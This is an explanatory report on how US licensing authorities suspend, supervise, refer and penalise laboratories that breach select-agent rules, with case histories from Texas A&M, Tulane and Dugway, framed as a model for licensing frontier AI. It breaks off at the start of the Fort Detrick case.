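# Suspension, remediation and referral: how licensing authorities enforce the rules on dual-use research, and what this offers for licensing frontier AI

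## What can a licensing authority do when a licensed laboratory breaks the rules?

Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but its results or materials could also cause serious harm. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine holds the same organism a terrorist would want, and a careless technician there can start an infection. Governments make some of this work unlawful without a licence. The authority that grants the licence can inspect the holder. When it finds a breach, it has to decide whether to stop the work, supervise the holder while it fixes the problem, hand the case to investigators, or do several of these. An authority that licensed the development of the most capable AI models would face the same decision, though no authority appears to require such a licence as of October 2026.

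The main American system of this type is the Federal Select Agent Program. Two agencies run it jointly: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that US law lists as potential severe threats to human, animal or plant health, or to animal or plant products. Examples in the programme's annual report for 2024 include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. At the end of that year, 230 organisations held a registration, the programme's word for a licence, and 8,902 people had approval to handle the agents.

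In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress said in 1996 that terrorists and other criminals can use such agents as weapons, that regulation should cover possession as well as transfer, and that people with legitimate aims should still have access for clinical work and research. The need for access rules out a simple ban. A law that punished only misuse would come too late, because anyone with a live sample can grow more of it.

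### Three jobs, one laboratory

In 2007 the CDC shut down the biodefence laboratories of Texas A&M University. The HHS inspector general, the department's independent watchdog, later listed thirteen alleged failures in *Select Agents and Toxins*, a record of settlements that does not name the university. Researchers had allegedly run experiments that put select agents into the air without the required approval, and people had worked with the agents without clearance or proper training. Three workers had raised antibody levels, and nobody investigated whether exposure in the laboratory was the cause. The university had also failed to correct some faults found in annual inspections. None of the researchers suffered lasting harm, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab violations*, and the university's president, Elsa Murano, said it took full responsibility.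 The university nevertheless denied legal liability, as every party to these settlements has done.

Facts like these give the authorities three jobs. They have to end the present danger, because untrained people are handling pathogens now. They have to see that the laboratory fixes the cause, which can take months and here meant training, records and a responsible officer who knew the regulations. And somebody has to establish who was at fault and punish them if they deserve it. These jobs take different amounts of time and require different proof. An inspector who finds an unlocked freezer of anthrax can stop the work before knowing who is at fault, but it would be unfair to impose a fine on the same evidence without giving the laboratory a chance to answer.

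Each of the programme's measures mainly serves one of these purposes. Suspension deals with present danger. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Compliance Infographics*, the programme uses it when a laboratory's failure to comply raises significant concerns for the health and safety of humans, animals or plants. A suspension can be full, stopping all licensed work at an organisation, or partial, stopping only work that involves certain agents, people, rooms or activities. It lasts until the laboratory has properly addressed the concerns.

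The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a very short letter dated 11 March, ordered a laboratory to cease all activities with select agents immediately and to store its stocks securely against theft, loss or release. The public copy does not name the laboratory, presumably because federal law bars the agencies from releasing registration records that identify a holder. Under such an order the experiments stop, but the laboratory keeps its pathogens and the same staff guard them. Only revocation, the permanent withdrawal of the licence, ends permission to keep the material. The programme reserves revocation for the most serious circumstances or for repeated failures, for instance when a laboratory is unwilling or unable to meet the requirements.

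The corrective action plan is the main formal tool for repair. In it, the laboratory sets out how and by what date it will correct each departure (the programme's word for a breach found at inspection), while the programme monitors progress and offers technical help. The plan is meant for serious and recurrent problems that do not present an imminent risk. Participation is voluntary, but laboratories are under some pressure to accept. A laboratory that declines must resolve every departure within 30 days. According to the 2020 version of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the offer comes in an "opportunity to show cause" letter. Such a letter normally asks its recipient to explain why the authority should not take harsher action.

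Referral means passing the case to a separate body that can investigate and seek civil or criminal penalties. It is a way to find and punish fault, but it does not directly stop the laboratory's work or correct its defects. Unless the programme also acts, the laboratory can keep working with those defects for as long as the investigation lasts.

An authority can use these measures together because they serve different purposes. The programme expressly allows referrals alongside its other actions, and it gives the issuing of a suspension as one example of a case serious enough to refer. It can also suspend a laboratory and require it to correct problems. Another order, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021) of 19 February, cited breaches of seven sections of the regulations, covering matters from security and biosafety to training and records. Inspectors had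 observed the breaches on a visit that ended on 22 January, and their report, sent on 1 February, set out the corrective actions the laboratory had to take before the programme would consider letting the work resume.

Texas A&M went through all three. The CDC stopped the work and planned to inspect the laboratories again before deciding whether research could resume, as The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reported. The inspector general negotiated a $1 million penalty. In practice these steps overlapped. By February 2008 the suspension had lasted seven months, and Murano said the university would pay promptly in the hope that the authorities would lift it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). Paying a fine doesn't fix anything in a laboratory, but an organisation whose work has stopped has strong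 reasons to settle every dispute with the government. A suspension can therefore strengthen the position of the people seeking the penalty, even if nobody intends it to.

### Who holds which power

The programme is based on two statutes that Congress enacted together in June 2002. The first, now section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires HHS to list the agents that threaten public health, set safety and security rules for them, and register those who possess, use or transfer them. The second, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, now in title 7, requires the Department of Agriculture to do the same for agents that threaten animals and plants. Some agents are on both lists, and the two departments had to set up a single registration for these so that a laboratory can deal with one agency. At the end of 2024, the CDC was the lead agency for 193 of the 230 registered organisations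 and APHIS for the other 37.

Different bodies handle inspection and punishment. The table follows the division set out in the CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, with details from the programme's annual report.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| CDC and APHIS | Inspect a laboratory, supervise repairs, suspend or revoke its registration, refer the case elsewhere |
| HHS inspector general | Investigate breaches of the HHS rules and impose civil penalties |
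| APHIS Investigative and Enforcement Services | Investigate breaches of the agricultural rules and pursue civil penalties |
| FBI | Run background checks on people who seek access, and investigate possible crimes |
| Federal prosecutors | Bring criminal charges |

So the CDC can close a laboratory in a day, but it has to ask another body to impose a fine. Enforcement is less separate from licensing on the agricultural side, where the investigators belong to APHIS, the same agency that grants the registration. If the laboratory is part of the federal government, the case may go to another department's inspector general. The programme notifies the FBI of every reported loss of an agent, so a notice does not necessarily imply suspicion. It attributes the vast majority of these losses to poor record-keeping.

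The power to suspend comes from 42 CFR 73.8, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations on *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*. It gives HHS four grounds for suspending or revoking a registration:

1. The laboratory, its responsible official or the person who owns or controls it is a "restricted person", a category in criminal law that includes convicted felons, fugitives and unlawful drug users.
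2. A federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects one of them of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent criminal organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power.
3. The laboratory does not meet the requirements of the regulations.
4. HHS determines that the action is necessary to protect public health and safety.

The third ground is so broad that, read literally, it would let HHS suspend a laboratory over a gap in its training records. The fourth does not require a breach. The regulation permits suspension on these grounds but never requires it, so whether a laboratory is suspended depends largely on officials' discretion. The programme has published a guide that classes departures from the rules as low, moderate or serious, but the guide describes the programme's practice and does not limit its powers under the regulation.

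A laboratory that receives an order must immediately stop all use of every agent the order covers and secure those agents against theft, loss or release, and it must follow any instructions from HHS on what to do with them. A revocation stays in force during an appeal, until the department reaches a final decision. The HHS rule, as it stood in January 2025, provided for appeals against denial and revocation but not suspension, while 7 CFR 331.8, the corresponding section of the Code of Federal Regulations for plant agents, provides for all three. Fixing the problems therefore seems to be the main way for a laboratory to regain a suspended registration for a human pathogen.

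Diagnostic work can continue during a suspension. The statutes exempt diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's or animal's specimen, provided they report it and then transfer or destroy it as the rules prescribe. This is probably why the programme told the laboratory it suspended in February 2021 that its diagnostic work could continue under certain conditions.

### What a breach can cost

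The 2002 statutes set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Official web pages still show those figures, but inflation adjustments have since raised the maximums. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) puts them at $435,272 and $870,549. The agricultural maximums, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjusted civil monetary penalties*, are each one dollar higher. These are the 2025 amounts. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off the next increase because a lapse in government funding had left the White House budget office without the October 2025 price data.

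The maximum applies to each violation, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis for civil money penalties*, so a badly run laboratory could in theory owe many times that sum. Actual settlements are far smaller. Texas A&M paid $1 million, then the record, for thirteen alleged failures that would have come to $6.5 million at $500,000 each, even if each counted as a single violation. Settlements of $165,000 (HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000*) and $30,000 in December 2022 (HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000*) are more typical. Suspending research for several months could easily cost a large university more than sums like these, which would make suspension the heavier punishment even though it is designed for safety.

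A laboratory that fails to correct a violation can face a higher penalty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determinations regarding the amount of penalties* counts it as an aggravating circumstance if inspectors had already cited the laboratory for the same or substantially similar conduct, if the responsible official knew or should have known of the violation, or if the violation contributed to someone's exposure.

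Criminal law covers a narrower set of acts. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of five years in prison for knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration, or for transferring one to somebody the sender has reason to believe is unregistered. A restricted person who knowingly possesses one faces up to ten years, and possessing one for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence. A registered laboratory that keeps bad records commits none of these crimes, so the programme and the civil investigators handle most ordinary breaches.

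### A licence is not a grant condition

A licence binds everyone who does the work, whoever pays for it. The duty to register falls on any "person", a term that in the 2002 statutes includes federal, state and local government bodies. While Texas A&M was suspended, it had an $18 million grant from the Department of Homeland Security for research on bioterrorism agents, but the grant gave it no right to work with any select agent. A funding condition binds only those who accept the money, and the usual sanction for breaking it is losing that money. The US government's 2026 policy on funding dangerous biological research is a rule of this kind, so a company that pays for its own experiments can disregard it. Voluntary guidance is weaker still, because a laboratory can ignore it and keep both its funding and its permission to work, unless an authority writes the guidance into a licence or a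 grant.

Officials can easily decide to stop work at a laboratory that is infecting its staff, or to keep one open that is only missing a signature. It is harder to decide when to stop work at a laboratory that has serious and repeated faults but has credibly promised to fix them and has had no accident so far. The regulations allow officials to suspend such a laboratory, and the programme's own practice allows it to keep working under a corrective action plan.

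## How does the US select agent programme choose between a corrective action plan, a suspension and a referral?

The programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* grades breaches and sets out the measures they can lead to. The choice depends broadly on how soon a fault could cause harm and how far it extends. When a danger is imminent, the programme can suspend the whole registration, or only close one room or stop one person's work if that would remove the danger. It offers a corrective action plan to a laboratory with many faults but no imminent danger. Referral depends more on conduct, such as whether the laboratory lied or keeps repeating a breach.

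These criteria seem stable, since the definitions the Federal Select Agent Program had online in December 2020 match the current ones, apart from the name of a CDC division. The programme warns that its examples are incomplete.

### How the programme grades a breach

After an inspection, officials grade each departure from the rules as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program defines a low departure as one that is unlikely to pose an immediate threat but falls short of safe and secure practice. Examples include poor warning signs, copying errors in the inventory and a missed annual drill. The laboratory must correct even these, because the programme believes they degrade the culture of safety. Repeating them can lead to enforcement.

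A moderate departure could become a threat, and will probably affect safety or security if the laboratory does not correct it. Examples include never carrying out its own annual inspection, working with avian influenza virus without a written policy for quarantining staff, and having a false ceiling that an intruder could get through without special tools.

Some serious departures are an immediate threat to health or security, while others show that the laboratory needs systemic improvement, even if nobody is in immediate danger. Letting someone without security clearance handle the agents is a serious departure, and so is a systemic failure to give staff their refresher training. A serious grade therefore does not by itself stop any work. From 2019 to 2023 the programme recorded 164 serious departures but marked only 34 items for immediate action, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's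 *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*.

Inspectors can also record matters without finding a breach. The Federal Select Agent Program's *eFSAP and Entity Inspections* (2019), a set of training slides, describes "general concerns", which need no response, and requests for information, which the laboratory must answer. The programme decides whether there is a breach after the laboratory sends the information.

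### From closer monitoring to revocation

A laboratory must correct any departure from the regulations and send proof, and most cases end there. The mildest further step is increased monitoring, in which officials follow the corrections closely and may make extra visits. The Federal Select Agent Program uses it when particular departures, or a history of repeated ones, suggest that a laboratory is having difficulty complying. The programme gives examples for every harsher measure but only defines monitoring and corrective action plans, so these lower steps are the hardest for a laboratory to predict.

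A poor compliance record can also lead to more routine visits. The CDC gives each laboratory for which it is the lead agency a complexity score, based on factors such as its size, the agents it holds, its work with animals and its compliance. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's inspection overview, a laboratory that scores 100 or more is likely to be visited every year between renewals of its registration, while one that scores below 100 is likely to be visited once in that period. These visits may be unannounced, in which case the responsible official is told the day before or on the day.

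The Federal Select Agent Program looks for a systemic failure before choosing a corrective action plan. Several serious, moderate or repeated departures from the rules can together indicate one. To give an example that is not the programme's own, a laboratory would be a likely candidate if it had let its training lapse, lost track of some of its inventory and repeated faults from its last inspection.

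The Federal Select Agent Program orders an immediate action when a serious departure from the rules presents a danger that the laboratory can reduce at once by stopping one activity or changing one practice. It sends an "immediate action letter" that sets conditions and a deadline. Many of its examples concern equipment and buildings, such as a safety cabinet whose airflow does not contain the agent, a broken autoclave for sterilising waste, or a high-containment laboratory where the air does not flow inward. If the laboratory stops using the cabinet or the room, work elsewhere in the organisation can continue. The letter may impose a partial suspension, or it may require only a change in practice, without stopping any work.

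A full suspension requires an imminent danger, and the programme imposes it through a "cease and desist letter". The programme's examples include a release that infects a worker, a security breach that makes theft imminent, and evidence that the laboratory let a restricted person use the agents. Some other examples fit the test less well: the absence of a responsible official, a systemic failure to keep and produce records, and a refusal to allow an inspection without reasonable justification. None of these necessarily puts anyone in danger, but each makes it hard for the programme to know whether a danger exists. If refusing an inspection did not lead to suspension, a laboratory hiding a violation might be better off refusing.

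Revocation is for laboratories that will not or cannot comply, and for those that cannot keep their agents secure even in storage. The examples are a false address on the registration, repeated unauthorised shipments to an unregistered organisation, and a security breach that puts stored agents in jeopardy. A suspended laboratory keeps its agents, so suspension is safe only if the laboratory can store them securely.

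### When the programme refers a case

A referral for civil penalties carries a recommendation that the investigators seek them. The grounds that the Federal Select Agent Program lists include:

- a full suspension
- a failure to address the departures that led to a corrective action plan
- repeated departures that the laboratory still has not resolved when inspectors return
- false information that the laboratory submitted knowingly
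- any departure that the programme considers a present danger

The last ground is very wide and would cover many cases that lead only to an immediate action. The programme can also refer a case without a suspension. In 2024 it suspended no laboratories but referred one to the APHIS investigators for breaching the inventory and records rules, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report.

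The programme refers possible crimes, such as knowingly submitting a false document, to the FBI. If a breach concerns another department's rules, the programme can refer the case to that department.

### How one measure leads to another

A laboratory that declines a corrective action plan has 30 days from receiving the inspection report to resolve every departure. If it misses that deadline, its registration can then be suspended or revoked, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. Thirty days may be enough to resolve three or four departures, but one inspection in 2022 found 23, and a laboratory in that position would probably have little choice but to accept a plan. A plan can allow far more time, and one that began in 2020 was still running in 2024.

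A laboratory that accepts a corrective action plan must submit progress reports on a timetable set by the Federal Select Agent Program. If it breaks the agreement, the programme may suspend its registration until it has resolved all the departures, and may also refer it for penalties. So the programme can suspend a laboratory over faults that did not justify a suspension when inspectors found them.

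The programme refers every full suspension to outside investigators, but can choose whether to refer a partial one. Stopping all work at an organisation therefore also starts a process that can end in a fine, whereas after a partial suspension officials can have the problem corrected without a referral. The rule is slightly ambiguous, because the list of grounds for referral describes departures that present an imminent danger, while the programme's definition of suspension is wider. A laboratory whose responsible official has resigned might argue that it falls under the definition but not the list.

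The programme's publications use the word "suspension" in two ways. In the severity document, it means a stop to all work at an organisation, and a partial stop counts as an immediate action. In the annual report, a suspension can cover a registration "in part or in whole". The annual report also sets a slightly lower threshold for suspension, since it requires a danger but does not specify that it must be imminent, and it reserves partial suspension for problems that are limited and not systemic. A count of suspensions using the severity document's definition would therefore leave out partial stops, while a count of immediate actions would include orders that did not stop any work.

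### How scale, intent and outcome change the response

Many kinds of breach appear at several points in the Federal Select Agent Program's document, and the table follows five of them. An empty cell means the document has no matching example, but the programme could still use that measure.

| Breach | Serious departure | Immediate action | Full suspension | Revocation or FBI referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
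| Agents in unregistered space | Inspectors discover agents there | One registered investigator handles agents there | Several investigators, or unregistered people, work there | FBI: an unregistered person knowingly possesses an agent |
| Inventory and records | The inventory is too inaccurate to account for the material | The same wording | The laboratory systemically fails to create, maintain and produce records | FBI: the laboratory knowingly submits a false document |
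| Transfer without authorisation | One transfer | | Several transfers | Revocation: repeated shipments to an unregistered organisation. FBI: a knowing transfer to one |
| Restricted experiment | Scientists do it without prior approval | Scientists do it after the programme has refused approval | | |
| Failure to kill an agent by the validated method | Staff do not follow the method | | The product leaves the organisation and may have exposed people, animals or plants | |

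In the first row, the outcome depends mostly on how many investigators are involved. One investigator who works in the wrong room may be careless, and stopping that person ends the problem. When several investigators do it, the organisation has probably lost control of where its select agents are, and officials cannot assume they have found every such room.

In the inventory row, the programme uses almost identical words for a serious departure and for a ground for immediate action: records so inaccurate "that material accountability is not possible". A laboratory with such records therefore cannot tell from the document whether it will have to stop work or only correct them. The two entries do not strictly contradict each other, because every immediate action starts from a serious departure. The document classifies lesser inventory faults more clearly. Copying errors are low departures,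 and an inventory that lacks several required details, such as the source and strain of its samples, is a moderate one.

Intent matters most in restricted experiments and false statements. Restricted experiments need approval in advance, for instance making an agent resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. Such an experiment may be equally dangerous with or without a request for permission, but a laboratory that goes ahead after a refusal has shown that it will ignore a decision it knows about, so the programme has less reason to trust its promise to stop. The programme also relies on the laboratory's documents to decide whether a fault has been corrected, so false documents undermine both the corrective action plan and any later decision to let work resume. Knowingly submitting them is grounds for referral to civil investigators and the FBI, even if the original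 fault was minor.

The programme's response also depends on the outcome of a release. A release that infects someone is a ground for full suspension, while one that only could have done so is a serious departure if the laboratory has not found the cause. Two laboratories with equally bad habits could therefore be treated differently because one was lucky. An infection is strong evidence that containment has failed, which is relevant to whether work should continue, although it would be a poor basis for assigning blame.

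### Deadlines and restoration

The programme aims to issue its final inspection report within 30 business days, counted from the Monday after the inspection ends. For an immediate action, the target is 10 business days. Officials use the time to review what the inspectors saw and collected, grade any departures from the rules and, where necessary, consult the programme's leadership and lawyers. They share significant safety or security findings with the laboratory immediately, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its reporting times for 2025.

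In 2025 the programme issued both of its immediate actions on time, one after four business days and the other after eight. Final reports took 19 business days on average, and 88 per cent met the target. Nearly all the late reports were delayed by a lapse in government funding, which limited the programme's operations from 1 October to 12 November. Afterwards it issued 19 reports that had taken between 38 and 57 business days. An authority that depends on annual funding can fall behind in supervising a laboratory for reasons that have nothing to do with the laboratory.

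A laboratory with an ordinary fault may wait six weeks for its report and then have another 30 days to correct the fault, which could therefore lawfully remain for more than ten weeks after the inspectors leave. If a finding requires immediate action, the laboratory receives it sooner and has to respond within 10 business days of receiving it. The severity document sets no deadline for a cease-and-desist letter. The laboratory that the programme suspended on 19 February 2021 received its order four weeks after its inspection ended.

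A suspension has no fixed length, but the Federal Select Agent Program gives an exact condition for ending it in two situations. A laboratory without a responsible official can resume when the programme approves a new one, and a laboratory that broke its corrective action plan has to resolve every departure from the plan, including minor ones, before it can resume.

The laboratory uploads evidence of each correction to the programme's information system, and the departure stays open until officials consider the response adequate. Officials can also mark a departure "conditionally closed". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023) gives the example of a long delay in repairs, where the laboratory can leave the fault uncorrected for now because the affected work has stopped until the problem is resolved. Officials used this option five times from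 2019 to 2022.

### Can a laboratory appeal?

A laboratory can appeal against a suspension, a revocation or the denial of an application. For human pathogens, the sentence on appeals in 42 CFR 73.8 omits suspensions, but 42 CFR 73.20 expressly includes them. The text of section 73.20 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, dates from October 2012 and was current to August 2026 (*Administrative review*, 2012). The laboratory must write to the HHS Secretary within 30 calendar days of the decision and state the factual basis for its appeal.

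An HHS suspension very probably stays in force during an appeal, though the rules are less clear on this point. The sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations that keeps denials and revocations of HHS registrations in effect until a final decision does not mention suspensions. The matching rule for plant agents does include them, so a suspension under that rule continues during an appeal. Under the HHS rules, the laboratory has to stop work as soon as it receives the suspension order, and nothing in either HHS section lifts that duty when it files an appeal. A suspension meant to deal with imminent danger would also be of little use if the laboratory could lift it by writing to the Secretary.

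The appeal stays within the department that made the decision rather than going to an independent tribunal. The Secretary heads the department to which the CDC belongs. Under the rule for animal agents, which CustomsMobile's *Administrative review* (2012) reprints, the appeal goes to the Administrator of APHIS, the agency that made the decision. Both rules treat the decision on the appeal as "final agency action", which in American administrative law normally means that the next step is a court. Neither rule sets a deadline for that decision, so a laboratory that accepts the findings will probably reopen sooner by fixing the problems than by appealing.

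### An invented inspection, from finding to restoration

Suppose a university is registered to work with the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. The steps in this example follow the programme's published rules.

Inspectors arrive on Tuesday 2 March 2027, after telling the responsible official the day before. By Thursday they have four findings. A principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) has been growing plague bacteria in a room that is not on the registration. A third of the staff have missed their refresher training two years running, although inspectors cited the same fault in 2025. The anthrax inventory does not give the source or acquisition date for many vials. Two doors have inadequate signs.

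The inspectors raise the unregistered room before they leave, and the investigator stops work that afternoon. The count of business days starts from Monday 8 March. On 16 March the programme sends an immediate action letter, because its grounds for sending one include one registered investigator working in an unregistered area. The letter suspends the investigator's plague work and closes the room, but the anthrax group keeps working. The university has to move the cultures into registered storage and respond within 10 business days. The programme may refer the case to the HHS inspector general at this stage but decides to wait.

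The final report arrives on 12 April, a week ahead of the target. Officials have graded the missed training as serious, the inventory as moderate and the signs as low. Because the training fault is a repeat and there is no longer an imminent danger, the programme also sends an "opportunity to show cause" letter offering a corrective action plan. The university could decline the plan and fix everything by 12 May, but it has several thousand vials to check, so it accepts. It promises to finish the training by the end of June and the inventory by the end of September, and to report on progress every month.

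The university moves the plague investigator's project to a registered room and uploads its evidence. In May the programme closes that finding and lifts the partial suspension. If the university had kept to its plan, the programme might have closed the other findings in the autumn without a referral.

Instead, the responsible official states in the progress report for June that everyone has completed the training. On an unannounced visit in August, inspectors talk to technicians who never attended, and learn that the official knew this when he signed the report. They also find two investigators growing bacteria in unregistered rooms. Unregistered work by two investigators and a broken plan are each grounds for full suspension, so the programme sends a cease-and-desist letter. All work with the agents stops, including the anthrax group's, and the stocks stay in locked freezers. The programme's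 own rules now require it to refer the case to the inspector general, and it also sends the false report to the FBI.

The university has 30 calendar days to appeal. It does not dispute the facts, so it uses the time to fix the problems. It appoints a new responsible official, subject to the programme's approval, trains the staff, completes the inventory and has the extra rooms added to its registration. Because it broke its plan, it must also correct the door signs before the suspension can end. Inspectors return in January 2028 and the programme lets the work resume in February, while the inspector general is still deciding whether to seek a penalty.

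## What happened when laboratories were ordered to stop?

The invented university reopened about six months after its full suspension. Real suspensions seem to last longer, and it is often harder to date their end than their start. Public records give a reasonably full account of four, at Texas A&M University, a primate centre in Louisiana and two Army laboratories. A 2021 letter gives the terms of a fifth, at a laboratory whose name the government has withheld. In 2025 the owner of a sixth laboratory halted research there without using any licensing power.

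### Texas A&M: an infection that the university did not report

On 9 February 2006 a scientist at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, which feels like flu but in severe cases can infect the central nervous system. She knew tuberculosis well but was neither trained nor authorised to work with *Brucella*. Her respirator and loose glasses would have been adequate for tuberculosis, but *Brucella* can enter through the eyes. Investigators concluded that she was infected this way while cleaning the chamber used in the experiment.

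Tests confirmed the disease only on 16 April. The scientist told the university, which had a legal duty to tell the CDC and did not. GAO, the audit office of Congress, set out this history in testimony in October 2007. CDC inspectors had visited 13 days after the exposure, before anyone knew of it, and recorded 47 departures from the rules but none of the violations that emerged later. GAO staff visited in November 2006 and asked directly whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. Officials who knew about the infection were at the meeting and did not mention it. The case came out because the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biodefence research, found it in documents it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The university then reported it in April 2007.

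On 20 April the CDC suspended *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all experiments at the university that put select agents into the air. On 30 June it extended the suspension to all select agent work on campus while it investigated reports that three more workers had signs of exposure to *Coxiella*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order before, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. The university said it had believed it had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain why it didn't report the *Coxiella* exposures, but not why it didn't report a confirmed case of brucellosis.

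In late July the CDC sent 18 investigators. They found that three vials were missing, that unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and that an aerosol chamber for animals opened directly into the laboratory. The university had also kept deficient records of the corrections it made after earlier inspections. Robbin Weyant, who ran the CDC's select agent division, wrote that the ban would remain until the university had dealt with every issue and investigators had returned to check, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that the CDC also threatened permanent revocation in its letter.

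Texas A&M expected to resume its biodefense experiments by the end of 2007. In late December the CDC was still withholding approval and had given no date, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007). The CDC was not due to visit again until early March 2008.

The inspector general pursued the penalty separately. In September 2007 the university had proposed to pay $10,000. Most earlier fines had ranged from about $12,000 to $50,000, and the largest that The Scientist mentioned was $450,000, which the University of California paid for shipping anthrax incorrectly. The university and the inspector general disagreed about the violations before they settled on $1 million, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. HHS OIG dates the settlement to 16 August 2008, six months after the university announced it.

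The university's offer rose a hundredfold in about five months. Its wish to end the suspension probably explains part of the rise, but the number of violations must have mattered too. A Missouri company with far fewer violations paid $110,000 in 2009 over three unauthorised transfers and documents that allegedly misled the CDC about two of them.

### Tulane: a bacterium in the wrong monkeys

In November 2014 two rhesus macaques fell ill at the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Covington, Louisiana. They tested positive for *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium found in South-East Asia and northern Australia. It causes melioidosis, which can lead to pneumonia. Scientists at the centre had been testing a vaccine against it in rodents, but the macaques belonged to a breeding colony and had no part in the research. Eight monkeys kept outside the laboratory eventually proved to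 be infected, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

In February 2015, the CDC ordered the centre to stop all research with select agents, according to Science's *Escape of dangerous bacterium leads to halt of risky studies at Tulane* (2015). The Independent's *Deadly bacteria release sparks concern at Louisiana primate lab* reported that the order halted about ten projects on various pathogens. Only one bacterium had escaped, but nobody knew how, so officials had little reason to assume that the other pathogens couldn't escape the same way.

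In March the CDC and the Department of Agriculture announced the end of their inquiry, in the CDC's *Conclusion of Select Agent Inquiry into Burkholderia pseudomallei Release* (2015). They had not identified the specific event that infected the monkeys, but they had found plausible ways it could have happened. Some workers were lax about fastening and removing their outer garments, so they could have carried bacteria out of the laboratory on the clothes underneath. Gant News reported that staff also frequently entered without appropriate protective clothing. The CDC said there was no evidence that the bacterium had spread beyond the campus.

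The centre could resume once the inquiry was over and it had corrected any problems. The inquiry ended on 13 March, within about six weeks of the order, so nearly all of the suspension came afterwards. The suspension's length is uncertain. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Primate Center regains permit to work with select agents* describes a two-year suspension that began in 2014 and ended with an announcement on 25 April. If the student newspaper counted from 2014, the permit came back in April 2016, about 14 months after the order date given in Science. If the two years ran from the order, the suspension lasted about 26 months. Either is a long time to correct how staff dressed, though the centre may have had other faults to fix.

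No penalty against Tulane came to light. The known cost is the ten projects, which lost at least a year.

### Dugway: live anthrax sold as dead

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed anthrax spores with gamma radiation and supplied them to government and commercial laboratories, which used them to develop protection for troops. The recipients did not need to be registered to receive dead spores. On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found a low concentration of live spores in a shipment.

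Dugway had prepared 86 batches between 2004 and 2015, tested each one and issued a "death certificate" for it. It later used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches it still had, and 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, among other places, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015).

The CDC did not suspend Dugway's registration for another three months. The Defense Department had stopped all shipments of inactivated anthrax on 23 July, which may have made a suspension seem less urgent. In August, Army investigators took samples at Dugway and found contamination outside the primary containment area but still within the enclosed laboratory. They told the CDC, which inspected Dugway on 27 and 28 August. The CDC suspended the registration for anthrax on 28 August and for all other select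 agents on 31 August.

The Army then ordered a wider stop. The Department of Defense (2015) announced on 3 September that Army Secretary John McHugh had directed an immediate safety review at all nine defence laboratories that handled live or inactivated select agents. The laboratories needed his personal approval to resume the activities he had banned. According to PBS NewsHour, he acknowledged that this would affect current research and said he expected to grant waivers. His approval was separate from the CDC's decision on Dugway, so a laboratory under both orders would have needed to satisfy both.

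Dugway had made a similar mistake eight years earlier. In April 2007 it shipped anthrax that it had certified as dead, and the recipient found live spores. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the HHS inspector general, told a House committee that the office had found Dugway ignored its own test, which had shown live anthrax, according to Federal News Network. Dugway had also received repeated citations for other safety violations. The later batches had passed their tests, so the two failures did not have exactly the same cause. The history is still evidence against relying on investigation alone, because the inspector general investigated a live shipment and Dugway went on shipping live anthrax for years.

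The Army's investigators concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments. They argued that the regulations were impossible to meet, because a laboratory can prove that a batch contains no live spores only by using up the entire batch in testing. They also pointed to a lack of research on whether damaged spores can repair themselves. These are reasonable excuses for some of the shipments, but they do not explain the contamination, or why some staff, as the investigators also found, had manipulated or carelessly produced the documents certifying that anthrax was dead.

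The investigators named twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians. One was a brigadier general who had commanded the laboratory, according to *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* (Burns, 2016). It is unclear when Dugway regained its registration or whether it faced a civil penalty. The stoppage probably had effects well beyond Utah, because Dugway was the only defence laboratory that produced such material on a large scale for outside customers.

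### Fort Detrick: a stop that ended in stages

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the world's most dangerous viruses and is the only defence laboratory equipped for maximum containment. In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised its waste failed. The institute switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which required many changes to equipment and working practices, according to Army Times (2019).

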